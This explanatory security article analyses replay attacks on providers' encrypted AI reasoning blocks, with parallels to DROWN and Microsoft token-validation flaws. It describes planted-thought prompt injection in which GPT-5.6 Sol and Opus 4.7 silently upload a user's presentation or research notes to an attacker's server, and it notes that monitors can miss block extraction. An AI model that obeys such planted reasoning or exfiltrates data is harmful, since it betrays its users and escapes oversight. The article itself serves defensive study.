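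For ClawBench, at least, the researchers could check the decoded text against known facts, because the invented customer's details are public. They examined 75 runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and 81 by GPT-5.5. The customer's name and email address appeared in both models' reasoning, but a password or session token appeared only in Opus's. The researchers warn against using this to compare the models, because the two may not have written the same details into their reasoning.

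The 6,708 sessions are logs that people published, knowingly or not, and that the researchers could find, so they are not a random sample. Panfilov and colleagues assume that private logs contain more secrets, because companies use agents on production systems and have less reason to clean logs they don't plan to share. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The scan also can't show whether anyone else decoded public blocks before the researchers did.

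There is better evidence that attackers use secrets in readable logs. *An update on our recent security incident*, published in November 2026 by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, traces a breach to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for others. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the key gave access to a store of coding-agent traces, and credentials left in those traces led to a tampered extension on Cursor's marketplace. The attacker did not need to decode any reasoning, but the case shows how much damage a few forgotten credentials in a large collection of logs can do, and the owner of the logs cannot search encrypted blocks for them.

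### Planting a thought in another session

In the cases so far, a cheaper model reads what a stronger one wrote. A stronger model can also read what a cheaper one wrote, and an attacker can use this to influence the stronger model.

An attacker outside the provider cannot forge a reasoning block but can get a model to write one. The attacker gives a model an instruction, inserts the block containing the model's reasoning about that instruction into a session log, and shares the log. When a victim resumes the session, the server accepts the block as genuine, and the victim's model receives the text as part of its own earlier reasoning.

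This is a form of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or a document. Usually a suspicious user or a monitoring program can inspect the material, but here the instruction is encrypted, so neither can find it.

Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated this twice. In the simpler test, they gave o4-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, a standing instruction to send copies of presentation files to an outside server. They captured the resulting block and replayed it to GPT-5.6 Sol with an unrelated request for a script to add a closing slide to a presentation. Sol wrote a script that added the slide but also uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server.

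The other test used a long research session from PostTrainBench, in which Opus 4.7 had been working in Claude Code. The researchers had Haiku 4.5 reason about an instruction to keep notes on the research method in a file and upload the file after each update. They put Haiku's reasoning block near the end of the session and then continued the session as a victim would. Opus 4.7 followed the instruction and uploaded the file after every change.

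The second demonstration is more worrying for research groups because the notes would describe unpublished work, and the agent sent them out repeatedly without being asked again. The researchers also suggest that someone could plant an instruction for a model to copy the block into further sessions, but they do not report trying this.

Both tests show that the attack was possible, but not how reliable it was, because the researchers give no success rates. They also do not compare a planted thought with the same instruction in ordinary text, so it is unclear how much more readily a model obeys something it takes for its own reasoning. Sol's script had to contain the code for the upload, which a user could have noticed by reading it carefully. But nothing in the readable conversation would have explained why the code was there, and people who ask a model for a script often don't read it line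 by line.

The victim also has to continue a session that contains the attacker's block. Someone who never resumes other people's sessions is safe from a poisoned public log, but may not be safe from other versions of the attack. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Matthew Green had already warned developers who offer a public chat window that outsiders might insert a reasoning block if they can get their own structured data into the conversation sent to the provider. He did not build such an attack, but he advised developers to sanitise the chat input.

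An attacker may also want to plant reasoning in a session of their own. Panfilov and colleagues mention that replayed blocks let a user invent a conversation in which the model has already produced compliant reasoning about a malicious request. They cite *Hidden in thought*, a 2026 paper by Khalil, Kassem and colleagues on pieces of reasoning that induce harmful behaviour when transferred. The attacker hopes that the model will continue in line with the reasoning it appears to have produced.

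### Reading and writing as separate permissions

A less protected model that can open a protected model's blocks could expose the secrets in them. If the protected model can open the less protected model's blocks, instructions planted there could change its behaviour. A provider can allow either kind of access without the other, and a rule that prevents one harm may not prevent the other.

OpenAI stopped its older models from reading GPT-5.6 blocks but still let GPT-5.6 read theirs, which allowed Panfilov and colleagues to get a thought from o4-mini into Sol. Anthropic's Fable 5 could also read its sibling models' blocks, although they could not read its own. The researchers do not report planting an instruction in Fable 5, and it might not have followed one.

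A provider could protect secrets by letting a model open a block only if that model is at least as well protected as the one that wrote it. Keeping out planted instructions would require nearly the opposite rule, which would let a model open blocks only from writers at least as hard to manipulate as itself. With both rules in force, blocks could move only between equally protected models, and customers would lose much of the freedom to switch models that the shared format was meant to give them.

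Even then, an attacker could try to get Opus to write a harmful thought and plant it in someone else's Opus session. This might be harder than using Haiku, although the demonstrations don't test that. A check on the model's name would not stop the attack. The boundary between accounts matters much more here than for distillation, where the attacker can do everything from one account. If each block worked only for the account that received it, an attacker could not decode one from a public log or plant one in a victim's session. But a colleague on another account could no longer continue a legitimately shared session with its reasoning intact.

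### Advice to publishers, and the logs already online

Panfilov and colleagues advise anyone who publishes agent sessions to remove all reasoning blocks first if the agent had access to private information. They also advise companies not to keep raw transcripts that contain these blocks in shared repositories or workspaces, even after cleaning the readable text. Some providers avoid the problem by discarding the model's reasoning trace without returning it.

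If the blocks are deleted, whoever resumes the session has to work without the earlier reasoning. For a log that people only want to read, the loss is small, because they couldn't read the blocks anyway. People who continue a stranger's session can also protect themselves by deleting the blocks before they start. The readable text still needs its own check, because 640 of the 704 items also appeared there.

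When an agent cleans the log, the publisher should delete the reasoning blocks after the agent has finished, because its reasoning about what to remove may go into a new block in the same log.

For logs that are already public, the researchers' advisory recommends treating everything the model reasoned about as disclosed, including material the publisher never saw. The owner of any password or key that the agent handled should therefore replace it soon. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026) describes leaving fake Amazon cloud credentials on decoy web servers. Over six days, a thief took 53 of them and tried to use them within ten seconds of each theft. Those credentials were in plain text and a script was looking for them, so a secret inside an encrypted block might last longer, but its owner cannot know how long.

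Taking a log down helps only if nobody has copied it. The providers' changes in the summer of 2026 stopped the researchers' attack, but a server still can't check which account or session an old block came from, because the block doesn't record either and providers can't change copies that people have already saved. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that the only remedy is to retire the old keys and refuse every block made with them. Until a provider does that, its systems can still decrypt the old blocks, and someone might find another way to get a model to reveal their contents. Retiring the keys would also stop customers from resuming old sessions with the reasoning intact, and it would not protect passwords that somebody has already decoded.

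## DROWN: an obsolete protocol that exposed modern web traffic

Web servers had a similar failure ten years before the reasoning blocks. *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker could decrypt connections protected by TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, by using a server that still accepted SSLv2, a predecessor from 1995. The attack worked even when the browser and the web server were both up to date, as long as the server that accepted SSLv2 used the same private key as the web server.

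### Why people left SSLv2 running

Researchers found serious weaknesses in SSLv2 soon after Netscape released it. In 1996 the cryptographers Wagner and Schneier predicted that their attacks on it would no longer matter once servers stopped accepting the protocol. Twenty years later, 17% of HTTPS servers (web servers that use TLS) still accepted it.

In their conference slides, Aviram and colleagues say that before DROWN, people commonly thought it was fine to leave SSLv2 on, especially for email, because it was better than no encryption. Mail servers that cannot agree on a form of encryption usually send the message unencrypted. On web servers, SSLv2 seemed harmless because modern browsers no longer used it. People overlooked what else the weak system could decrypt, as they do with a cheap AI model that has few secrets of its own.

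### What the attacker records

At the start of a TLS connection, the browser and the server need to agree on a secret that eavesdroppers can't learn. In RSA key exchange, a common method, the browser generates a 48-byte secret and encrypts it with the server's public key. Decrypting it takes the matching private key, which only the server should have. Both sides then use the secret to derive the keys for the rest of the connection.

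An eavesdropper can record all of this but can't read it unless they later learn the secret, which lets them decrypt the whole recording. In DROWN the attacker records about 1,000 connections and can expect to decrypt one of them. One may be enough, because it can contain a password or the cookie that keeps a user logged in.

### How the old server's replies narrow down the secret

RSA treats the secret, once the browser has padded it to a standard length, as one very large number, m. The browser computes c = m^e mod N, where N and e make up the public key and "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. The attacker has c and cannot work back to m, but can change it in a controlled way:

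c · s^e mod N = (m · s)^e mod N

The result is the encryption of m times s, so the attacker can multiply the hidden number m by any s without knowing m.

The padding has a fixed format that begins with the bytes 0 and 2, so m must lie in a narrow range. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to exploit this if a server reveals whether a decrypted message has the right format. The attacker sends the server many encrypted multiples of m. Whenever a multiple has the right format, it must lie in the narrow range, which rules out most of the remaining candidates for m.

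As a small example, suppose N is 1,000, the hidden number is 237, and the right format means a number from 200 to 299. The attacker starts with those 100 candidates and tries the multipliers 2, 3, 4 and so on. The first to succeed is 18, because 18 × 237 is 4,266, which leaves 266 after division by 1,000. That success rules out all but 11 of the candidates. The next, at 22, narrows them to 237 and 238, and the one after that, at 35, narrows them to 237. Real values of N have more than 600 digits. Bleichenbacher's method became known as the "million-message attack" because of the number of tries it needed.

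TLS servers defend against this attack in two ways. When a message has the wrong format, the server makes up a random secret and continues as it would if the format were right. It also sends nothing encrypted with the new keys until the client has proved that it knows the secret. The attacker can't do that, so the connection fails in the same way whether the format was right or wrong.

SSLv2 servers make up a random secret too, but they send an encrypted reply immediately, before the client has proved anything. SSLv2 also includes deliberately weak "export" ciphers, a legacy of American restrictions on exporting cryptography, in which only 40 bits of the key are secret. That allows about a trillion possible keys, few enough for a computer to try them all. The attacker can use the old server as follows:

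1. Multiply a recorded ciphertext by a chosen number and send the result to the server as the start of an SSLv2 connection.
2. Try every possible 40-bit key on the server's reply until one fits.
3. Send the same ciphertext again and see whether the same key fits the second reply.

If the format was right, the server finds the same secret in the message both times, so the key is the same. If it was wrong, the server generates a new random secret each time and the keys differ. Comparing the keys therefore reveals whether the format was right, which the random secrets were supposed to hide. When the format is right, the attacker also learns the last five bytes of the decrypted number, which makes the search much shorter than Bleichenbacher's.

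With these ciphers, an SSLv2 server expects a 5-byte secret, so it treats a recorded TLS message, with its 48-byte secret, as badly formed. The attacker gets around this by multiplying the hidden number by fractions close to 1, such as 7/8, until a result has the form SSLv2 expects. The chance with 7/8 is about 1 in 7,774, so the attacker needs many recordings. Finding one that works takes roughly 10,000 tries, and working out its secret takes about 10,000 more. Each try needs two connections, so the total is about 40,000 connections.

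### Why a strong TLS server did not help

The attacker sends the altered messages to the SSLv2 server, so it doesn't help that the 48-byte secret is far too long to guess or that the TLS server never reveals whether a message was well formed. Both protocols use the same padding format, and the ciphertext is not tied to the protocol it was made for. An SSLv2 server with the private key will therefore decrypt it and respond according to SSLv2's rules. Aviram and colleagues call this insufficient *domain separation*, meaning that nothing prevented material from one protocol from working in the other.

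The browser never makes an SSLv2 connection either, so banning the old protocol from browsers, as their makers had done, gave no protection.

### The cost of the attack

The general version of DROWN works against any SSLv2 server that accepts export ciphers. It takes about 2^50 trial decryptions, or roughly a quadrillion. Aviram and colleagues estimated that a simple program on ordinary processors would take 114 days and cost $21,000. They rewrote the program for graphics cards and ran it on 200 rented Amazon machines, where it finished in under eight hours and cost $440.

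A faster version of the attack relied on a bug in OpenSSL, an encryption library that many servers use. SSLv2 lets a client send part of an export key unencrypted. From 1998 or earlier until March 2015, OpenSSL also accepted unencrypted bytes for the stronger ciphers, where the protocol allows none, and put them in place of bytes from the secret. An attacker could replace all but one byte of the secret, find that byte among 256 possibilities, then move on to the next, so the attack no longer needed a large computation. The researchers could recover the secret of one TLS connection out of 100 in under a minute on a single computer, using about 27,000 connections to the server.

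At that speed, an attacker can interfere with a connection while the browser is still setting it up. Many connections use Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which the browser does not send the secret encrypted with the server's RSA key. OpenSSL (2016) told users that recordings of those connections were still safe, but an attacker using the faster version could pose as the server and get the browser to use RSA instead.

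### Keys shared with a mail server

The SSLv2 service could be on a different machine from the web server, often the company's mail server. In early 2016 Aviram and colleagues scanned the internet for servers that accepted SSLv2, and then for other servers that used the same keys.

| Type of server | Accepted SSLv2 itself | Exposed to the general attack, counting shared keys |
|---|---|---|
| All HTTPS servers | 17% | 33% |
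| HTTPS servers with certificates that browsers trust | 10% | 22% |
| Mail servers on port 25, the standard port for passing on mail | 28% | 50% |
| Mail servers on port 465, for encrypted connections | 8% | 40% |

The 33% comes to about 11.4 million web servers, of which nearly 5.5 million did not accept SSLv2 themselves. In those cases, an administrator who tested only the web server would have found nothing wrong. The faster attack threatened 26% of all HTTPS servers.

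Organisations shared keys because certificates, which vouch for a server's public key, could cost money, and because using one key on several machines made it easier to spread traffic between them. Certificates also had no field limiting them to one version of the protocol. After Heartbleed, a serious OpenSSL flaw from 2014, many administrators replaced their compromised certificates but kept the same key, so some may not have understood what the key was for.

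Others believed they had already turned SSLv2 off by removing all its ciphers from the list their server offered. But because of another OpenSSL bug, the server did not check a client's choice against that list, so a client could pick a cipher that was not on it and still connect.

Sharing a key could even expose a server to attack through a protocol it did not use. One example was Google's QUIC, then experimental, which relied on a settings message signed with the server's key. An attacker who used the SSLv2 service to forge that signature once could impersonate the server indefinitely. Aviram and colleagues estimated that the general version of this attack would cost about $9.5 million, and Google said it would change the protocol.

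### The repair and how long it took

An operator could stop DROWN by turning off SSLv2 on every service that shared the key. On 1 March 2016, two months after learning of the attack, OpenSSL (2016) published an advisory announcing a release that left SSLv2 out by default. The release also removed the 40-bit ciphers completely, so the general attack would fail even if someone turned SSLv2 back on.

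The alternative was to give each service its own key. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a paper on the costs of software failures, argues that this would have kept an SSLv2 service from undermining TLS. Aviram and colleagues, however, think separate certificates may help against an attacker who only listens, but an attacker who can interfere with the connection could still use any certificate with the right name on it.

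According to SecurityWeek's *DROWN Vulnerability Still Unpatched by Most Cloud Services*, the security firm Skyhigh found 620 of 653 cloud services still vulnerable a week after the announcement. Only 5.1% of affected providers had fixed the problem, compared with 92.7% in the first week after Heartbleed. DROWN was harder to exploit than Heartbleed, which may have made it seem less urgent, and operators also had to find every service that used the same key.

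Far fewer sites were vulnerable by 2022. Ramchandran (2024), in *Sunsetting DROWN Test*, reports that the security company Qualys surveyed 134,236 sites in May of that year and found 250 vulnerable, or 0.2%. Qualys surveyed a different set of servers from the 2016 scan, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but the drop is too large for this difference to explain all of it. SSLv2 itself has lasted longer. Kopriva (2025), in *SSL 2.0 turns 30 this Sunday*, counted nearly 423,000 public internet addresses where a server still accepted it. The count does not show how many of those servers share a key with a modern service.

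### How DROWN compares with the reasoning blocks

The shared key is the closest parallel to DROWN, if AI providers do use one key for everyone's reasoning blocks, as Matthew Green inferred in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. Server operators shared keys mostly for convenience, whereas AI providers wanted their models to read each other's blocks. Neither attack reveals the key, because the attacker only needs a system that has it and will use it on whatever an outsider sends.

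The less protected system was the SSLv2 server in DROWN and a cheaper model such as Haiku 4.5 in the attack on reasoning blocks. The DROWN attacker has to alter the ciphertext thousands of times, which the tag on a reasoning block would prevent. The tag doesn't stop someone using Haiku, because they send the block unaltered.

In both attacks, activity on the stronger system looks normal. In DROWN, the TLS server handles ordinary visits while the 40,000 probes go to the old service. Panfilov and colleagues warn that monitoring the stronger model may miss the extraction entirely. DROWN should be easier to detect for anyone monitoring the old service, because tens of thousands of connections over a nearly unused protocol would stand out, whereas a request to copy out a block is one of many that a popular model receives.

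Both cases also had early warnings. Aviram and colleagues complain that vendors give up compatibility only when an attack is practical, although the first sign of a weakness can mean trouble later. Green's replays were such a sign for the reasoning blocks.

An SSLv2 server leaks a little at a time through a mathematical flaw, and the attacker has to calculate the secret from thousands of replies, whereas a model can write out the whole text. The DROWN attacker recovers the exact secret and can confirm it by decrypting the recording. A model's copy may contain mistakes, though Panfilov and colleagues found that 82% to 89% of their copies, depending on the provider, were within 5% of the original length.

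The repairs also differ. Operators could switch off SSLv2 with little disruption because up-to-date browsers did not use it. But customers pay for Haiku 4.5, so a provider that wants to keep selling cheap models has to limit which reasoning blocks each one can open, much as separate keys would have limited what an old mail server could decrypt. Providers can make this change centrally, so only a handful of companies had to act, compared with the operators of millions of servers for DROWN. Those companies had changed how they open reasoning blocks by August 2026.

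## Microsoft cloud tokens accepted by the wrong service, 2023 and 2025

In two failures in Microsoft's cloud after DROWN, a service accepted a token it should have rejected. Neither required breaking any cryptography, whereas DROWN exploited weak cryptography in an old protocol. In 2023, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government read American officials' email by signing tokens with a key meant for consumer accounts. In 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that a token issued for his own test organisation also worked on other organisations and could have given him control of almost any of them.

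### What a service should check in a token

When someone signs in to a cloud service, the login system gives their app an *access token*, a piece of data that the app sends with each later request in place of a password. As with a reasoning block, the provider issues the token, and the client stores it and sends it back unaltered.

The login system signs the token with a private key. Any service can verify the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to create signatures. A service therefore doesn't have to contact the login system about each token. It only needs an up-to-date list of public keys, which Microsoft publishes at a fixed web address.

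The rest of the token is mostly a set of fields, called claims. Microsoft's documentation on access tokens explains them at length, but the main ones are these:

| Field | What it contains | What the service should check |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The login system that made the token | The service trusts this issuer, and the signing key belongs to it |
| Audience | The service the token is for | It is this service |
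| Tenant | The customer organisation the token belongs to | It is the organisation whose data the request asks for |
| Subject | The user, or a program acting by itself | This user or program may see the data |
| Scope | What the app may do for the user | It covers this action |
| Expiry | When the token stops working | That time has not passed |

A *tenant* is Microsoft's term for one organisation's separate area of its cloud, with its own users and data.

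Suppose an employee of company A has a token for the calendar service. If her app sends it to the file store, the token's audience does not match the service. If the app sends it to the calendar service but asks for company B's appointments, the token's tenant does not match the data requested. The signature is valid in both cases, so the service detects the mistake only if it compares the audience and tenant with the request. Microsoft's documentation calls accepting a token meant for another service an example of the confused deputy problem, which Hardy described at Tymshare.

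### A consumer key that worked on business email

Microsoft has one login system for consumers, such as people with an Outlook.com address, and another for organisations, called Entra ID (formerly Azure Active Directory). Each has its own signing keys. A service should never accept a token signed with a consumer key as proof that someone is an organisation's employee, such as a member of State Department staff.

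The hacking group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained a private consumer key from 2016. With that key, the group could create a token with any contents and a valid signature. This alone would have exposed consumer mailboxes. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how the key also came to work on business email.

Customers wanted to build applications that accepted both consumer and business accounts, so in September 2018 Microsoft started publishing the keys for both at one shared address. It updated its documentation to explain which keys were for which accounts. Microsoft also gave developers a library of ready-made code that checked a token's signature, but it did not extend the library to check whether the key was the right kind for the account.

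In 2022 the developers of Microsoft's email system switched to the shared address. They wrongly assumed that the library did all the necessary checks, so they did not add the missing one. From then on, when a token for a business mailbox arrived with a consumer key's signature, the email system found the key on the shared list, confirmed that the signature matched and opened the mailbox.

The key list that Microsoft now documents gives the issuer that uses each key. A consumer key is valid only for the consumer issuer, while a business key is valid for any organisation's issuer, which the service completes by filling in that organisation's tenant number. A service that compares the token's issuer with the one listed for the signing key will refuse a business token signed with a consumer key.

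Microsoft attributes the mistake partly to its email developers, who did not add a check that the documentation required. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) emphasises that Microsoft had not adequately updated the software that both it and its partners relied on. The Board's explanation is more convincing, because a written requirement that Microsoft's own email team missed was a poor safeguard for everyone else. The Board also notes that the stolen key could have given access to other applications, including some from outside companies whose code didn't validate tokens properly.

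The key should not have been valid by then. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but postponed the change because of difficulties. It was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them altogether after the process contributed to a major outage. Nothing alerted the responsible teams that old keys were still active.

### Who lost email, and who noticed

Storm-0558 got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts in May and June 2023, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Victims included the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group could have read far more, because the key and the missing check together gave it access to essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's business email service. Microsoft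 believes the group chose few targets partly to avoid detection.

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June its security staff noticed unusual access to the email system, and the next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The department's rules compared the applications opening mailboxes with those that normally did. Big Yellow Taxi had given false alarms before, and the activity could have been innocent, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft.

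Few other victims could have done the same, because the rule used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. When the Commerce Department learned a week later that it was also a victim, Microsoft turned the log on but could not provide earlier entries, because it had never collected them.

Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or compromised somebody's device. On 26 June it found that they were using tokens its login system had not issued, signed with a consumer key. Microsoft no longer signed anything with that key, so any token signed with it had to be forged. This helped investigators trace the group's activity through Microsoft's records.

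Between 24 June and 3 July, Microsoft revoked the key and updated its software so that consumer keys no longer gave access to business data. Storm-0558 switched to phishing almost immediately, which suggests the forged tokens had stopped working.

### The unanswered question about the key

In September 2023, Microsoft gave a probable explanation of how Storm-0558 got the key. A signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, known as a crash dump, which wrongly included the key. Staff then moved the snapshot to a debugging system on the corporate network, where the group could reach it through an engineer's compromised account.

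On 12 March 2024, Microsoft corrected this account, saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key. Its leading theory was still that the key had left the secure system through an operational error and that the group had found it in the debugging environment, but it had no evidence of the theft itself.

The Board strongly criticises Microsoft's delay in correcting its September account. Microsoft realised soon after publication that the account was inaccurate and admitted this to the Board in November, but did not tell the public for another four months. By the end of the review, Microsoft had pursued 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer, and still did not know how or when the group had taken the key. Customers therefore couldn't know whether Microsoft had fixed the weakness that let the group take it.

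The missing check is much better understood than the theft. The Board concludes that if the check had been in place, the intrusion would not have affected the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other business customer. Personal accounts would still have been exposed.

### One organisation's token used on another

Microsoft's services often act for a user. When a user asks for a new group, for example, Exchange may need to create it in the organisation's directory. As Mollema explains in *One Token to rule them all*, Exchange could do this with an *actor token*, which let it act as any user in a tenant. Exchange put the actor token inside a second token that named the particular user. The login system signed the actor token, but the outer token was unsigned.

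Mollema thinks Microsoft should never have built this design. An actor token lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it. It bypassed Conditional Access, the rules an organisation sets for who may sign in and from where. Microsoft gave customers no log of when it issued one. Because the outer token was unsigned, a service with one actor token could create any number of outer tokens, each for a different user, without contacting the login system again.

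Outsiders could also get actor tokens, because a customer that ran some of its email on its own servers could hold a credential for Exchange, and so could a researcher with a test organisation.

In July 2025, while preparing talks on these tokens, Mollema changed some of their fields to see what would still work. He sent them to Azure AD Graph, an old interface through which programs read and change an organisation's directory. In one test, the signed actor token belonged to his own tenant, but the unsigned outer token named a different tenant. He expected the interface to deny access, but it returned an error saying that the user did not exist, which meant that it had accepted the token and looked for the user in the other tenant. When he tried again with a real user in that tenant, he got the data.

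The interface had not checked that the tenant in the signed token matched the tenant whose data was being requested. The signed part correctly identified Mollema's organisation, but the victim was specified in the unsigned part, which anyone could write.

An attacker who posed as an ordinary user could read names, personal details, group memberships, security policies and the recovery keys for some encrypted computers. By posing as a Global Administrator, who has full control of a tenant, the attacker could also create accounts and change permissions. The attacker could then access email, files and anything else the organisation ran on Microsoft's cloud.

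The attacker needed the victim's tenant number, which is public, and an internal number for one of its users, which Mollema concluded was not hard to get. Organisations often give guest accounts to people from other organisations, and he estimated that an attacker could have followed these links and, within minutes, gathered the information needed to compromise most tenants. He tested only the separate steps, and only on his own tenants. No setting would have protected an organisation from the attack.

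Some government customers may have been safe, because Microsoft runs separate national clouds with their own signing keys. Mollema thinks a token from the ordinary cloud would probably have failed there, but he had no access to a national cloud and could not check.

### The repair, and whether anyone had used the flaw

Mollema reported the problem to Microsoft on 14 July 2025, and the company had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. On 6 August, Microsoft also blocked the use of customers' credentials to obtain actor tokens for the old interface. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-55241 on 4 September, and Mollema published his account on 17 September.

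The official record, Microsoft's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability*, classifies the flaw as improper authentication. That fits the unsigned token, because the interface accepted its claim about the user's identity without proof. But the actor token inside it was authentic. The interface did not check whether an actor token for one organisation gave any right to act in another, which is closer to missing authorisation.

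Practical 365's *Death by Token* notes that the flaw received a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible, and had gone unnoticed throughout Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative, a security programme announced in November 2023. Microsoft knew about the general danger. Six days before Mollema's report, its security executive Naresh Kannan (2025), in *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access*, described a campaign to stop services from impersonating users to other services without proof that a user was involved. More than 200 engineers had worked on it and dealt with over 1,000 cases. Kannan did not say how many remained, and Mollema complains that Microsoft had not disclosed which services still used actor tokens.

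Microsoft found no abuse of the flaw in its internal records. Customers could only partly check this themselves. Changes made with an actor token usually left an entry in the organisation's audit log with an unusual combination of an administrator's address and a Microsoft service's name, and Mollema published a search for such entries. Reading data through the old interface left no record that customers could search. According to Elastic's *Azure AD Graph Activity Logs*, Microsoft did not give customers a log of requests to the interface until early 2026. So the claim that nobody copied a directory unnoticed depends on records that only Microsoft has seen.

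### Why one weak check was enough

In both failures, the token's signature passed validation and many services could read its format. Even if most of those services had checked every field correctly, their users would not have been protected, because the attacker could present the token to a service that did not. In 2025, the service that failed to check tokens properly also controlled everyone's permissions, so an attacker who got in could create an account with the right permissions and then use the better-protected services normally.

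Storm-0558 forged its tokens, which required a stolen key. The login system gave Mollema a genuine actor token, and he used it where it should not have worked. His case is therefore closer to the replayed reasoning blocks, which were also genuine.

The distinction affects which repairs help. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud companies keep a record of each token they issue and check it before accepting one. Google rebuilt its login system largely on this principle after hackers broke into it in 2009. Such a record would have exposed Storm-0558's forgeries, since Microsoft had never issued them, but it would not have stopped Mollema, whose actor token would have been in the record. The Board also notes that the method doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's login system.

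It also recommends a separate signing key for each customer, which limits what a thief can do with one key. Oracle requires each customer to have its own key pair. Separate keys would have stopped the 2025 attack only if the old interface checked Mollema's token against the key of the organisation whose data he was requesting. If the interface instead looked up the key of the organisation named in the actor token, it would have found Mollema's own key and still accepted the signature.

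The Board also recommends binding a token to a particular request or network session. Amazon's cloud goes further by having the client sign each request, so an eavesdropper who copies a signed request can only repeat the same action. An actor token, by contrast, worked for any user and any request to the service it was made for.

### What still depends on each developer

Microsoft has since updated its libraries to check automatically whether a key is the right kind for the account. The Board wants each cloud company to go further and use the same authentication libraries in all its services, because Microsoft's use of several made it harder both to check keys correctly and to fix the problem. A fix to a common library reaches every service that uses it. But the email developers had also relied on a shared library, and they made their mistake because they overestimated what it did.

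Some checks are hard to put in a library. Microsoft's *Secure applications and APIs by validating claims* tells developers to confirm the audience, the tenant, the subject, and the app acting for the user before they release data. It also says, "Never allow data in one tenant to be accessed from another tenant." A library can compare the audience with a value the developer has set, but it can't determine which customer owns a record unless the application stores and uses that information.

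A service that checks the tenant correctly can still admit too many callers. Microsoft warns that if a service checks only the tenant, and that the token identifies someone or something in it, it may admit every automated program in the organisation along with the human users. Microsoft also tells developers never to decide access by email address, because an organisation's administrators, and sometimes its users, can control what appears in that field. Much as in the invoice example, the developer still has to check whether a particular caller may have a particular object.

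Closing an old interface removes the need to keep its checks correct, but customers' software may depend on that interface. Microsoft has been asking developers to stop using Azure AD Graph since 2019. In *June 2024 update on Azure AD Graph API retirement* (krbash, 2024), the company postponed the first stage of the shutdown from June to August 2024 and planned to extend the shutdown from new applications to existing ones after January 2025. A year later, *Important Update* (krbash, 2025) reported that some applications still had extended access, which would end in early September 2025. Elastic found in 2026 that the interface still answered requests in most tenants.

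Use of actor tokens has declined faster. Microsoft's *Retirement announcement for Azure ACS* set 2 April 2026 as the last day on which SharePoint Online, its file-sharing service, would rely on the Access Control Service, the older system that issued them. Microsoft's *Remote Event Receivers in SharePoint Online will be retired* (2026) confirms that one set of SharePoint features that depended on the service stopped working properly that day. Mollema's later slides, *Hacking Every Entra ID Tenant With Actor Tokens*, report that Exchange Online and SharePoint Online no longer accept actor tokens, and that Microsoft seems to use them less internally.

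An organisation that doesn't want to wait for Microsoft can block Azure AD Graph itself. According to Elastic, administrators have to change a setting on each application separately, and most have not done so because some of their older software still needs the interface.

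## Binding reasoning blocks to account, conversation and model

An access token identifies the organisation and service it is for, so a service can reject a misdirected token by comparing those fields with the request. The reasoning blocks that Panfilov and colleagues replayed in July 2026 gave a server less to compare. A block's header could name the model that wrote it, but apparently not the account or conversation. The researchers find it unclear why providers left these out, and in their paper's appendix they propose a way to add them. Anthropic and OpenAI have since deployed their own checks, which are stricter than the proposal in some ways and looser in others.

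### Adding the account

The simplest change is to put the customer's account identifier in the block's associated data. When a client sends the block back, the server gets the caller's account identifier from the request's credentials and rejects the block if the two identifiers differ. If a client edits the identifier in the block, the tag becomes invalid. The provider doesn't need a database to track ownership, because each block includes its owner's identifier.

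This check would protect public logs and shared sessions, but it would not prevent distillation, where customers send their own blocks to a cheaper model.

Panfilov and colleagues also want the server to generate an unpredictable nonce (a number used only once) for every block and to ensure that none repeats. With many common ciphers, two messages encrypted with the same key and nonce can reveal information about each other. If all customers' blocks are encrypted with one key, those two messages could belong to different customers.

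### Chaining the blocks of a conversation

Binding a block to its conversation is harder, because customers have good reasons to change conversations. They fork them (go back to an earlier point and try something else), compact them, and move them to cheaper models. If a block were valid only after the complete original transcript, all of this would break. The researchers therefore propose tying each block to its session and to the block just before it:

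τₙ₊₁ = H(user_id ‖ session_id ‖ H(τₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

The paper defines only τₙ, but the other symbols have conventional meanings:

- τₙ is the reasoning text in block n.
- H is a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short string. Changing one character of the text changes the string, and nobody can feasibly find a second text that gives the same one.
- ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end.
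- user_id and session_id identify the account and the conversation.
- salt₁ and salt₂ are extra values, normally random. Associated data is unencrypted, so without a secret salt somebody could guess at the reasoning, hash the guess and see whether it matched.
- τₙ₊₁ is the result, which the server puts in the associated data of the next block.

τ stands for reasoning on the right and for a hash on the left, which is a little confusing, so it is easier to call the hash a *link*.

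Suppose a customer with account A asks Claude Opus 4.8 to find a bug in a payroll program, then to fix it, then to write a test. The session is S, and the three blocks contain the reasoning R1, R2 and R3.

| Block | Link in its associated data |
|---|---|
| 1 (finding the bug) | H(A ‖ S ‖ a fixed starting value ‖ salt₁) |
| 2 (fixing it) | H(A ‖ S ‖ H(R1 ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁) |
| 3 (writing the test) | H(A ‖ S ‖ H(R2 ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁) |

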